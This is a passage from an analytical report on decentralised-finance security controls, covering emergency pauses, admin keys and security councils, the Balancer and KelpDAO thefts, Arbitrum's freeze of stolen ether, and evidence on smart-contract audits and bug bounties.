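More recent response times look much faster, partly because of how Elem and Talmon measured them. Among the 601 exploits in which an emergency control could have helped, they found 130 in which someone used one, and they verified the details of 52. They measured from when someone raised a credible alert or detected the attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured from the start of the incident. Elem and Talmon also chose well-documented cases. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show how much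 faster teams have become.

| Who triggered the control | Cases | Usual time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a fixed set of keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated body, such as a council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Many controls failed, so the mean overstates how well they typically worked. Controls that stopped a whole protocol or network had a mean success of 40.4% but a median of 10%. Controls that stopped a single function or account had a median of 25.8%.

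Votes appear to be the slowest method and the most successful, but their 87.8% score is an unweighted average of five very different cases. Three scored 100%: the fork after The DAO theft, a hard fork of Gnosis Chain, and MakerDAO's response when the dollar-backed token USDC lost its peg in March 2023. A vote on the Sui blockchain after a theft from the exchange Cetus scored 73%, and VeChain's blocklist scored 66%.

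In The DAO, Gnosis and Sui cases, the stolen money was already trapped before the vote. The DAO's thief had to wait out a lock, and earlier freezes held the money on Gnosis and Sui. The Sui freeze covered $162 million of the $220 million stolen, or about 74%, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 73% that Elem and Talmon credit to the vote. MakerDAO was dealing with a price fall, not a theft. These votes mostly decided what to do with trapped money, and they are not evidence that a vote can stop a theft in progress. Elem and Talmon caution that the figure is closer to a measure of recovery than of containment.

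The data only weakly support Elem and Talmon's claim that delegated bodies are the "sweet spot" between speed and legitimacy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible when many fall near 0 or 100, the 16-point gap between the 38 keyholder cases and the nine delegated ones has a standard error of about 15 points and could easily be due to chance.

In two thefts, people paused the protocols fairly quickly and limited further damage, but did not save the money that the attackers targeted first. In October 2024 a council at the lending protocol Radiant Capital took just under two hours to contain a theft across several blockchains, by which time the thief had about $50 million. In May 2025 the team behind Cork Protocol paused its remaining markets within roughly an hour of an alert, but the attacker had already drained the target market.

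### Balancer's two kinds of pool

The theft from Balancer on 3 November 2025 is close to a natural experiment because the same flaw affected both pools that the team could pause and pools that it could not. A Balancer pool holds several tokens and sets their prices by formula. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*, by Certora, a security firm that had worked with Balancer for four years, traces the theft to a rounding error. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the code rounded that amount down and charged slightly too little.

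The rounding error was normally negligible. But users could also trade a pool's own shares within the pool, and Balancer let them owe shares temporarily during a trade. The attackers used shares they did not yet own to remove most of a pool's tokens, then traded in the nearly empty pool, where the error was proportionally large. This lowered the calculated value of the shares, so the attackers could repay what they owed cheaply and keep the difference.

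Balancer originally gave its pools a pause function that expired, so that eventually nobody could interfere with them. It had already expired for version 5 pools. Version 6, introduced in early 2024, had a four-year pause window. The change came after a flaw in another type of pool cost about $1.2 million in 2023 (Harrison, 2026, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*). Balancer's contributors concluded that they could have prevented any losses if every affected pool had allowed a pause. They also began working with the monitoring firm Hypernative, which requested the power to pause pools directly in January 2025 (Hypernative, 2025).

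The attacks on Balancer began at 07:45 UTC. Hypernative's emergency controls activated within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later they had frozen every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. The freeze worked before anyone knew the cause, a rounding error that Certora identified at 10:30. The pause protected $19.3 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Large depositors then withdrew their money safely, which shows that a pause on trading need not trap users.

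Payment Expert's *Open source proves vital in $128m Balancer hack* (2025) quotes Balancer's statement that it had paused every pool it could. The remaining option for the version 5 pools was to remove the money before the thieves did, as friendly hackers had done at The DAO. Balancer and Certora rescued about $4.1 million from at-risk pools this way, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

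Elem and Talmon, citing Balancer's own review, put the total theft at $94.8 million, while Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported an early estimate of $128 million. AMBCrypto calculates that Balancer and its helpers recovered or protected 38% of the stolen money, but this includes the $19.3 million that the pause kept in the pools, so the share they got back was smaller.

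The comparison between the pools is imperfect. The attackers may have started with version 5 because those pools held more money or could not be paused. They also might not have emptied every version 6 pool, so $19.3 million is the most the pause could have saved there. Still, the pools shared the same flaw and team and were exposed on the same day, so comparing them provides better evidence than an average over unrelated thefts. The case is also evidence that a modest loss can lead to a valuable control, since the longer pause window came after a loss of about $1.2 million and may have saved many times that amount, though only for users who had moved to the new pools.

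Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause expire only after the code has reached security milestones, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that code has certain properties) or a long bug bounty with no critical findings. This probably would not have saved the version 5 pools. Balancer had commissioned several audits and run bug bounties, and in 2022 Certora had formally verified some properties of the stable pools, but those properties did not rule out the rounding error. Balancer might have passed the milestones and let the pause expire anyway.

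After the theft, Hypernative asked for power to pause pools in Balancer's third version, which did not have the flaw, citing its success with version 6. Alea Research (2026) lists a vote on the request for 9–13 January 2026. Balancer's business did not recover. A co-founder closed the company Balancer Labs and, in *On the Future of Balancer*, cited legal exposure from the theft. *[BIP-918] Operational Restructuring for Balancer* explains that the theft and poor market conditions had made it impossible to meet the targets of a growth plan approved two months earlier.

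In September 2026 Balancer's chief executive, Marcus Hardt, proposed winding the protocol down. From 30 October all pools would allow only withdrawals, and token holders would share the $9 million treasury. According to Harrison, Hardt wrote that he had underestimated how much the theft would continue to limit adoption. Deposits had fallen to $58 million from a peak of over $3 billion, but that peak was in 2021, before the theft, so the theft explains only part of the decline. Two weeks before the proposal, Balancer had disclosed another bug, which cost users more than $200,000. It was in the original pools, which could not be paused.

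### Whose loss came first

The dates suggest that losses often prompt new controls, but not always at the project that lost the money.

| Date | Change | Earlier loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | MakerDAO gives bidders in its auctions more time | Its own, days before |
| July 2023 | Two developers propose a standard circuit breaker, ERC-7265 | Other projects', including Euler's |
| Early 2024 | Balancer introduces pools with a four-year pause window | Its own, in 2023 |
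| By early 2026 | The lending protocol Euler adopts a pre-execution check | Its own, in March 2023 |
| April 2026 | Flying Tulip adds a circuit breaker on withdrawals | Other projects', days before |

In these five cases, the projects that had lost money corrected the specific weakness their loss had exposed. MakerDAO changed its auctions, and Balancer lengthened the pause that had expired too soon. Euler lost $197 million in March 2023 to a thief who turned a healthy account into one open to liquidation in a single transaction. It recovered the money through negotiation and now has an assertion that forbids such transactions. People reacting to thefts at other projects favoured general limits on outflows, which makes sense because they did not know what flaw their own code might contain.

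Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet started work on ERC-7265 at a programming event in Tokyo in April 2023, a month after the Euler theft. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reports that they wanted to prevent such losses and took the idea from Umee, a protocol that already limited its outflows. Their standard would delay or reverse withdrawals above a threshold that each protocol sets. Bank and Dumonet found that sudden outflows of more than 25% are rare except during a theft. A threshold at that level would avoid most false alarms, but a thief could take $50 million from a protocol holding $200 million before the circuit breaker took effect.

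There is little sign that the standard spread widely. Three years later, Klas wrote that the field had yet to build a shared framework for outflow limits, and members of Aave's community were still asking for flow limits after the Binance theft. Klas observes that people propose a circuit breaker after every big exploit, so a lack of losses does not explain the limited adoption. A more likely reason is that each protocol has to choose its own limits and exemptions, so a common standard saves only part of the work.

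Flying Tulip, a project led by the DeFi developer Andre Cronje, added its withdrawal breaker within days of the April 2026 thefts. Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, objected that a circuit breaker run by people gives attackers a new target. MakerDAO's experience gives his objection some support. Its protocol once had an emergency shutdown that token holders could trigger, and Elem and Talmon say it was removed partly because someone might trigger it maliciously.

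The seriousness of Egorov's objection depends on what a stolen key can do. A thief with a key that can only pause the service, like those in Klas's system and Balancer's early design, could stop it but not take deposits. A key that can also raise the outflow limit is more dangerous, because a thief could remove the limit before exploiting a bug.

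## Admin keys, security councils and default settings

The mildest power that developers can keep over a protocol is the ability to pause it. An admin key may also let its holder change limits or upgrade the code, and a thief who can upgrade the code can steal every deposit. Many teams have held such a key since launch so that they could correct their own mistakes. Because these teams already had central control, a loss could only affect how tightly they restricted the key or whether they kept it.

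### Ways to limit a key

A single key controls an ordinary blockchain account, so whoever steals the key can do everything the account can do. A multisig removes this weakness by requiring several keyholders to sign. A timelock makes each change public and delays it for a set period, often two days, so that users who distrust the change can leave before it takes effect. A security council is a small named body that a community authorizes to act in emergencies, usually through a multisig and often without delay.

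Controls on admin and signing keys have often failed at bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, because a few keys may control very large sums. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026. In 10, thieves or insiders misused an admin key, causing losses of $176 million. In another 11, attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve payments themselves and took $1.1 billion. The average loss was about $18 million in the admin-key hacks and $100 million in the signing-key hacks. Bridges with more money to protect are probably more likely to require several signatures, so the difference is not evidence that requiring them makes theft worse.

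Requiring several signatures helps only if a thief has to steal each key separately. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of nine keys in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of collecting at least five is about 1 in 30,000. The Ronin bridge released funds with five of nine signatures, and attackers obtained five in March 2022. They did not need five separate thefts, because one company ran four of the signing computers and still had access to a fifth.

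A timelock addresses a different danger, that a thief with the right keys will change a contract's rules and exploit the change at once. Ahmadvand and colleagues had timing data for seven hacks in which attackers first made a privileged change, such as installing new code or a new owner. In four of the seven, the attackers took the money within an hour of the change. At DIMO the gap was 24 seconds. A public warning is useless at that speed unless the contract also delays the change. When Ahmadvand and colleagues simulated the hacks with a 48-hour delay and an emergency stop, defenders could cancel the malicious change in six of them. The simulation assumes that somebody is watching, and some real timelocks let a privileged account skip the delay.

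These remedies are old, but bridges still lose money because they have not adopted them. Of the 29 hacks in the catalogue that exploited a bridge's setup rather than a bug, 20 have happened since 2023, and all 20 repeat a kind of failure that had occurred by 2022. This repetition is limited evidence that bridges ignored earlier losses, because the catalogue sorts these hacks into only four kinds and omits bridges that learned from others' losses and escaped attack. But it does show that several very large thefts did not lead every bridge to adopt the remedies.

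### Compound's seven-day wait

Delays also slow the correction of mistakes. In late September 2021, token holders of the lending protocol Compound approved an upgrade to the contract that rewarded users with COMP, the protocol's own token. An error in the new code let some users claim far more than they had earned. Compound had a guardian who could pause functions such as new borrowing, but neither the guardian nor anyone else could switch off the reward payments.

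Any correction to Compound's faulty contract had to go through seven days of governance: two for review, three for voting and two in a timelock. The contract held about 280,000 COMP, worth around $80 million. On 3 October, while the correction was still pending, someone called a public function that added about 202,000 more, worth over $60 million. Users' deposits were never at risk. Some people returned the excess tokens, but Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could do little except ask for them back.

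The timelock accounted for only two of the seven days, so removing it would still have left the error in place for five. A narrow power to stop reward payments would have helped much more and, like any key that can only pause, would have been fairly safe to grant. Compound required the same slow procedure for stopping a payment as for rewriting the contract, although only rewriting the contract needed it.

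### Keyholders as targets

When a project makes its code harder to attack, thieves have more reason to target its staff. On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from the trading protocol Drift after gaining control of an administrative key. Galaxy Research (2026) reports that they spent six months infiltrating the project and did not exploit a bug in its contracts. The theft brought in roughly $1.6 million for each day of preparation. Few project teams can be as patient as attackers who expect that kind of return, particularly if the attackers work for a government, as investigators believe they did at Drift.

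Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend separating the keys that can move assets from the keys that can stop a bridge. A project can then allow quick pauses, as Balancer did with its pause-only address, while requiring more signatures and a long delay for upgrades. Attackers who spend six months infiltrating a team must still wait out that delay while their upgrade is publicly visible.

### KelpDAO's single verifier

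Some settings amount to admin keys, though they aren't usually called that. KelpDAO invests depositors' ether to earn rewards and gives depositors a token called rsETH in return. The token circulates on about 20 networks besides Ethereum. To move rsETH off Ethereum, the holder locks it in an escrow contract, and the bridge issues the same amount on the other network. When the holder brings it back, the escrow contract releases the original after receiving a message from that network.

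One blockchain cannot read another, so the escrow contract has to rely on an outside party to confirm that the message is real. Kelp's bridge used a messaging system called LayerZero, in which services called verifiers watch one blockchain and confirm its messages on another. Each application chooses its verifiers and how many must agree. Kelp required only one, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the system. Anyone who could get that verifier to confirm a false message could empty the escrow.

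The attackers never obtained the verifier's keys. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), they tricked one of the company's developers in March and used the resulting access to tamper with two of the servers that supplied the verifier with data about events on other networks. On 18 April they also disabled the outside servers whose data might have exposed the false information. The verifier then confirmed a message that nobody had sent. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

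At 17:35 UTC the escrow released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in a single transaction. Kelp paused its contracts 46 minutes later, which was quick compared with the cases that Zhou and colleagues studied. The pause blocked two more forged messages, attempts that Kelp values at over $100 million. The escrow still held 40,373 rsETH, worth about $101 million, so the pause could have saved roughly that much there at most.

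A limit on withdrawals could have saved most of the rest. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate that Kelp would have lost only $1.04 million with an emergency stop after an hour and a $1 million allowance that refills over a day. Few operators of large bridges would accept an allowance that small. The group's rubric for grading bridges gives top marks to any limit of 5% of a token's backing per day. With that limit, Kelp would have lost about $19 million, which is a more realistic estimate and still less than a tenth of what the thieves took.

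Before the theft, Kelp's users and the protocols that accepted rsETH could have looked up the number of verifiers and the account that could change it, because both were on public record. LayerZero's report describes that account as an ordinary one, which a single key controls. A second verifier would therefore have given limited protection against a thief who stole that key, because the thief could have changed the setting back. Teams that use such an account often told Ahmadvand and colleagues that they split the key between several people off the blockchain, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

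### The run on Aave

The thieves could not have sold so much rsETH without crashing its price, so they used most of it as collateral for loans. The lending protocols still valued it as if ether backed every token. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) reports that seven addresses borrowed $194.9 million in ether and a related token, mostly from Aave. In January, Aave had raised the amount some users could borrow against $100 of rsETH from $72 to $93. At the old limit, the same collateral would have supported roughly $30 million less in loans.

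Aave's guardian, a multisig that needs five of nine signatures, froze the rsETH markets 77 minutes after the theft. By then the thieves had borrowed ether and had no reason to repay it. Other depositors understood that the pool might not be able to repay everyone. A lending pool pays withdrawals in the order people request them, using funds that haven't been lent out. Galaxy Research cites an estimate that the main Ethereum pool would be short by only 1.5% if all holders of rsETH shared the loss. Even so, depositors had reason to withdraw immediately, because they could avoid that shortfall and because waiting might leave them unable to withdraw at all.

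Aave's deposits fell from $26.4 billion to $17.9 billion within two days. Its main pools of ether and dollar-backed tokens ran out of money to pay withdrawals, which left about $5.1 billion of dollar-backed deposits at least partly stuck. Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) aptly compares the episode to a bank run. Aave's code worked as its developers had intended. Its lending competitor Morpho, which keeps each market's losses separate, had only about $1 million exposed to rsETH, but depositors withdrew from it too.

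Aave's founder and a coalition of other projects then organized a rescue, called DeFi United, which raised more than $300 million in ether and dollar-backed tokens. On 6 May Aave's token holders had the thieves' positions liquidated. The 89,567 rsETH they seized were returned to Kelp's escrow or destroyed. This restored the backing of rsETH, so its holders suffered no lasting loss. But none of the seized rsETH went toward repaying the debt, which left a deficit of about $195 million in the lending pools' accounts. *When the Peg Breaks* found that the full deficit remained at its later valuation date.

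Critics of the rescue worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover the losses. If protocols expect a rescue, they have less reason to check the bridges behind the tokens they accept. Galaxy Research concluded that Kelp's single verifier had, in effect, admin-level power over Aave's ether markets. Aave's token holders had never knowingly voted to grant it that power.

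### Who chose one verifier?

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called the loss a "direct consequence" of Kelp's single-verifier setting and stated that LayerZero had recommended using several verifiers. Kelp answered on 20 April that it had followed LayerZero's documented default. The two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024, and Kelp said it had never received a specific recommendation there to change the setting, according to Unchained.

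In early May, Kelp published screenshots in which someone it identified as a LayerZero employee approved the setting, according to yyctrader in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. Kelp also said that the teams had discussed its integration in eight meetings over about two and a half years without LayerZero raising a serious concern. In a reply quoted by Unchained, LayerZero said that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one. LayerZero repeated in its full report that Kelp went from two required verifiers to one.

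Both accounts could be largely true. Kelp may itself have reduced the number of verifiers, and LayerZero's staff may have told it that this was fine. The security company OpenZeppelin says LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers while the default was one. LayerZero says nearly all its defaults required several, and that any single verifier named in its templates was a dummy meant to make developers choose their own. An independent researcher known as Banteg could not prove which setting Kelp had started with.

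LayerZero now advises applications to record their settings explicitly, even when they match the default, because this leaves evidence on the blockchain that somebody made a deliberate choice. An application that relies on defaults leaves less evidence of whether its team made a decision and what it was, which may be why the argument was hard to settle.

Kelp's single-verifier setting was not unusual. The data company Dune examined about 2,665 LayerZero application contracts that had been active in the previous 90 days and found that 47% required one verifier, 45% required two and about 5% required three or more, according to ForkLog. The 47% is a share of contracts, although people usually quote it as a share of applications. An application may have a contract on each network it serves, and LayerZero's description of Kelp as 0.14% of all its applications implies a total of only about 700.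 Dune's count therefore does not show what share of teams chose one verifier, but it does make it hard to regard Kelp's setting as one that a sensible team would have avoided.

### How a shared provider changed the rule

Adding a second verifier would have meant updating about 1,250 of those contracts individually, and some teams would have delayed or never heard the advice. LayerZero could get a similar result by changing what its own verifier would sign. On 19 April, one day after the theft, it announced that its verifier would no longer sign messages from any application that used it as the only verifier. Those applications had to add another verifier or switch to a different one to keep working.

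This is unusually good evidence that a loss caused a change. LayerZero had previously signed for whatever setting an application chose, and had promoted that freedom as an advantage. The safer setting already existed and had not suddenly become cheaper. LayerZero also gave the theft as its reason, although it took longer to accept any blame. On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted that it had been wrong to act as the sole verifier for high-value transactions. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier insistence that its system had worked as intended.

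Commercial pressure may have contributed to the apology. Kelp had announced that week that it would move to a system run by a competitor, Chainlink, and Solv Protocol followed with more than $700 million in tokenized bitcoin. But LayerZero had changed its signing policy weeks before either announcement, so the departures cannot explain that change, although fear of them might.

LayerZero changed its defaults more slowly. Its *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026), published on 4 June, set 9 July as the date when every route between networks in the current version of its system would require at least three verifiers by default. LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026) reported that the change was complete except for about 0.5% of routes. The change affected only applications that relied on the defaults, not those whose teams had chosen their own settings. A team that wanted a single verifier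 could still use one run by a company other than LayerZero.

More verifiers are safer only if an attacker cannot deceive them all at once. Two verifiers that got their data about other networks from the same servers would have approved the same forged message. LayerZero's verifier now compares several independent sources before it signs, and the company is writing a second version of the software so that one flaw does not affect both. Ahmadvand and colleagues caution that different addresses on a blockchain do not prove that different organizations control them. Ronin's nine keys had the same problem.

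The power to change everyone's default settings is an admin power, even when it is used to improve them. A LayerZero multisig controls the defaults, and an application that relies on them trusts its signers completely. At the time of the theft, changing the defaults required three of five signatures. LayerZero planned to raise this to five of seven in June and seven of ten by the end of the summer. It also disclosed that a signer had used the signing device for a personal trade about three and a half years earlier, and that it had removed this person.

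LayerZero advises teams to set their own configuration so that they do not depend on its multisig. A team that does this is protected from harmful changes to the defaults but does not automatically receive improvements to them. Relying on the provider may well be safer for a small team that rarely reviews its security.

### Taking stolen money back

The thieves moved part of the borrowed ether to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, and left 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's security council can change the network's core contracts without delay. About 58 hours after the theft, the council temporarily altered the contract that carries messages from Ethereum so that it could send a message in the name of any account without that account's key. The council used this to transfer the thieves' ether to a frozen wallet, then restored the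 original contract.

Arbitrum said it had acted on information from law enforcement about the thieves' identity and had not affected any other user, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) noted that the money could move again only by a further decision of Arbitrum's token holders. The token holders later voted to give it to the rescue effort.

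Sui's community had intervened in a similar way after the theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, but it divided the decisions differently.

| | Sui, 2025 | Arbitrum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total theft | About $220 million | About $292 million |
| Amount frozen | $162 million | $71 million |
| Who acted first | Validators, who confirm the network's transactions | A security council, with at least nine votes from 12 |
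| Method | Validators refused the thief's transactions | The council changed a core contract and moved the ether |
| Who decided what happened next | A vote weighted by stake, with 90.9% in favour of recovery | Token holders, who voted to release the ether to the rescue |

On Sui, the first step only stopped the thief from spending the money, and taking it out of the thief's accounts required a vote. On Arbitrum, the council took the ether before token holders could vote. A vote would have been too slow, because the thieves could have moved the ether off Arbitrum during the debate. They started moving their other ether to new wallets immediately after the council acted.

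The amounts don't show that Sui's method works better, because each community could reach only the money on its own network. The KelpDAO thieves held another 75,700 ether on Ethereum, which has no security council, and recovering it against their will would have required something like the fork after The DAO. The thieves could have kept the $71 million by moving it sooner, and future thieves will presumably move faster.

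Such powers are more common than the term "permissionless finance" suggests. Elem and Talmon report that Bybit, in the scan VeChain objected to, found active functions for freezing funds in 16 of 166 blockchains and judged that another 19 could add one with minor changes, for a combined 21%. Some networks have a list of blocked addresses in their code, as BNB Chain has had since a theft of about $570 million from its bridge. Others, such as Sui, let validators load a list while the network is running.

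A search for freezing functions can miss some of those able to freeze money. Arbitrum's council used a general power to rewrite a contract, adding the function it needed on the day of the freeze. Operators who can upgrade a network quickly have much the same ability, even if its current code has no blocklist.

### Whether anyone should have this power

The case for such powers is easiest to make after a theft. At Kelp, the verifier failed and the pause came too late to save the largest sum. The council then recovered about 29% of the ether that the thieves had gathered, without apparent harm to other users. Opponents of such powers would have had to justify to Aave's depositors why, on principle, twelve people should not retrieve $71 million when they could.

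The objection is that the council could use the same power again. Galaxy Research points out that the procedure would work against any account on Arbitrum, for any purpose. The recovery was possible because the council can act without a delay, but this also means users would have no time to leave if someone deceived, bribed or threatened nine members. Attackers spent six months targeting Drift, which held far less than a large network does, so they might put at least as much effort into a council like this one.

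The power to freeze funds also attracts legal claims that a network without it could ignore. No court could reach the stolen ether while the thieves controlled it. After it was frozen, people with court judgments against North Korea over terrorism argued that it belonged to the country's government and should go to them, and they served a restraining notice. Arbitrum's token holders, who now controlled the ether, had to defend in court their decision to transfer it to the rescue. A US judge allowed the transfer to continue on 8 May.

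L2BEAT, which rates networks built on Ethereum, treats councils like Arbitrum's as a temporary support. It places Arbitrum at Stage 1, and a network must remove its council's unilateral power over upgrades to reach Stage 2. According to Galaxy Research, no major network of this kind had done so by April 2026. Arbitrum's community may feel less urgency to remove that power after just recovering $71 million. Elem and Talmon describe the same danger in national emergency powers, which governments can keep renewing long after the original crisis. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948.

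Galaxy Research asks communities to publish, before the next theft, the conditions under which a council may act. This seems sensible but incomplete, because a thief who has obtained the keys can ignore a published policy but not a limit in the code. For instance, the code could let a council freeze an account immediately for a few days but require a vote or a longer delay to move the money. Arbitrum could then still have acted as quickly as it needed to, and nine people could no longer reassign anyone's property on their own.

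StakeWise issues a token representing ether that helps to secure Ethereum. The thieves who attacked Balancer in November 2025 took some of these tokens. StakeWise's emergency multisig destroyed tokens the thieves held and issued replacements, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise's community later voted to give up the power to do this. Users no longer have to trust the multisig's signers not to take their tokens, but the signers can no longer rescue them this way after another theft. A count of only the controls adopted after losses would miss this change, because StakeWise had the control before the theft and gave it up afterwards.

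## Audits and bug bounties for smart contracts

In an audit, outside specialists review a smart contract's code, usually before launch, and report flaws for the team to fix. Audits avoid the objections that pauses, admin keys and security councils provoke, because they give nobody power over users' money. Slock.it dropped its plan for outside audits of The DAO in 2016, but such audits have since become common. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023, revised October 2025) draws on nearly 10,000 audit reports and finds that 46% of 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025 had hired an auditor before launch.

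### What auditors check

The team gives the auditors a particular version of its code and documents that explain what the code should do. Both sides agree on which contracts to review. Over the next two to four weeks, the auditors scan the code with programs that recognize common mistakes, run it in a test environment and read it line by line. TechTarget's *What a smart contract audit is and how to conduct one* recommends comparing the code with the documentation, since code can be free of common bugs and still do the wrong thing. Auditors may also study incentives, for example by checking whether a lending protocol's collateral rules would protect lenders in a crash.

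The auditors then rank the flaws by severity, the team fixes the ones it chooses to, and the auditors check the changes. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Euler Vault Kit Smart Contracts* (2024) is a typical final report, with separate sections for the review's limitations, its findings and the findings the client has resolved. The client decides whether to publish the report, as CUHK Business School notes.

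An audit does not cover code that the team writes afterward. It usually also excludes the team's computers, its keys and the settings the team chooses later, such as KelpDAO's single verifier. Zhou and colleagues compared 30 audit reports from six firms with the causes of 181 incidents.

| Type of weakness | Incidents it contributed to | Reports that mention at least one example | Average share of known examples a report mentions |
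|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistakes | 42% | 97% | 35% |
| Flaws in a protocol's design, such as relying on a price that a trader can manipulate | 40% | 63% | 14% |
| Failures of people and outside services, such as stolen keys | 30% | 47% | 5% |

The auditors probably checked more than these figures include, because Zhou and colleagues counted only what each report stated explicitly. But the ranking is plausible. Auditors concentrate on coding mistakes, although design flaws contribute to almost as many incidents.

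### How a bounty differs

A bug bounty usually begins after launch and stays open indefinitely. Anyone may examine the live protocol, and the team pays only for reported flaws, with larger rewards for more serious ones. An auditor, by contrast, earns the same fee regardless of how many flaws they find. The largest bounty that Landsman and colleagues record is $10 million, paid in 2022 for a flaw in the Wormhole bridge.

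Audit contests fall between conventional audits and bug bounties. On the platform Code4rena, an average of 70 reviewers examine a project's code for three to seven days and compete for shares of a prize pool. Code4rena reports more than 950 serious flaws from about 280 contests, or roughly three per contest.

Bug bounties may pay less than theft. Someone who finds a flaw that exposes $200 million might receive $1 million for reporting it, so the team relies on that person being honest or afraid of arrest. Small projects may also attract few people willing to look for flaws.

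### Buying an audit before anything goes wrong

The 46% figure refutes the claim that projects adopt controls only after losing money themselves. It doesn't refute the claim that the DeFi community as a whole adopts them only after losses, because the theft from The DAO came years before any of these launches. More than half of the teams launched without an audit, although they could have learned from that theft and others.

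Projects may accept audits more readily than pauses because audits can bring in money immediately. CUHK Business School reports that publishing an audit raises the price of a project's token by about 10% relative to the market within two days. If that gain exceeds the fee, the audit pays for itself even with no chance of an attack. A pause has no such advantage if investors dislike the power it gives the key holder.

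Landsman and colleagues found signs that protocols hire auditors for both safety and publicity. Protocols were more likely to hire an auditor if they used oracles, services that supply smart contracts with outside data such as market prices but also give attackers another way in. Protocols with more Twitter followers were also more likely to hire one, and protocols whose tokens traded on an exchange were more likely to choose a large firm.

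### What six large thefts changed

Landsman and colleagues studied whether a theft from one protocol makes other teams more willing to pay for an audit. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that has particular reason to worry with the change in a group that has less reason.

Suppose that before a theft, 25% of new protocols with oracles and 20% of those without hire one of the largest auditors (these figures are invented). After the theft, the shares are 32% and 22%, increases of seven and two percentage points. If both shares would have risen equally without the theft, the theft accounts for the five-point difference.

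Landsman and colleagues applied this method to thefts from Poly Network, BadgerDAO, the Ronin bridge, Binance's bridge, Euler and the Orbit bridge. Together these cost about $2.2 billion between August 2021 and December 2023. For each theft, they compared protocols launched in the six months before with those launched in the six months after, then pooled the results. They call an auditor "top-tier" if it ranked among the three largest by recent market share, so the term is only an indirect measure of quality.

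| Protocols with more reason to worry | Change in hiring top-tier auditors | Change in hiring smaller auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Those that use oracles | +5.1 points | −5.0 points |
| Lending protocols | +1.7 points | −5.2 points |
| Those on several blockchains | +1.4 points | −1.9 points |

The only statistically significant changes are the two in the first row and the lending protocols' move away from smaller auditors. Top-tier hiring rose 5.1 points from its usual rate of 23%, a relative increase of about 22%. But the use of smaller auditors fell by almost the same amount, so the thefts seem to have changed which auditor these teams hired without leading more of them to hire one.

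The design provides the comparison group that the aftermath of The DAO lacked, but it depends on the assumption that nothing else affected the two groups differently. The FBI advised investors in August 2022 to check whether protocols had been audited, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Both events fall within the periods compared by Landsman and colleagues, who argue elsewhere in the study that both changed the demand for audits.

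The periods also overlap. A protocol launched in January 2022 counts as "after" the Poly Network and BadgerDAO thefts but "before" the Ronin theft. Landsman and colleagues analyse the launches around each theft separately, but some "before" launches may already reflect a reaction to an earlier theft, which would make the estimated effect too small. The method also compares different teams, so it cannot show that any one team changed its mind. For example, some teams that would have hired a small auditor may have cancelled their launches instead.

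It is also odd that protocols that run on several blockchains show no clear change, since they tend to depend on bridges and four of the six thefts were from bridges. This may be partly because Landsman and colleagues include some exposure to bridges in their definition of oracle use.

### After a project's own loss

Teams reacted more strongly to a theft from their own protocol than to one elsewhere. Landsman and colleagues report that a theft from a team's own protocol raised the probability of starting a bounty within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. Applying their regression result to that 10% gives a rise of about 14 points, which still more than doubles the rate. After one of the six large thefts elsewhere, the more exposed protocols' use of bounties rose by only about a quarter.

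Among protocols that had used a smaller auditor, the odds of moving to a top-tier firm were more than three times as high for those that had been hacked as for similar ones that had not. Hacked protocols that already used a top-tier firm showed no clear tendency to leave it, but they too became somewhat more likely to add a bug bounty.

These comparisons cover 1,179 larger protocols and adjust for features such as size and funding. They cannot rule out every other difference between hacked protocols and the rest, but such a large rise soon after a theft is hard to explain without the theft.

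### Whether audits prevent thefts

About 4% of the protocols were hacked within six months of launch. The odds were roughly a third higher for those with an audit, even after Landsman and colleagues adjusted for the features they could measure. The likely reason is selection bias, meaning that the audited protocols already differed from the others. Teams with complicated code have more reason to buy an audit, and their code has more flaws for a thief to find.

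Landsman and colleagues first tried to correct for this by matching 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 unaudited ones of similar size, design, funding and popularity. The difference in hacks shrank enough that it could be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from audits cutting the odds of a hack by 18% to raising them by 62%, so if the pairs were alike, the average audit does not provide much protection. However, the paired protocols may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as the difficulty of their code.

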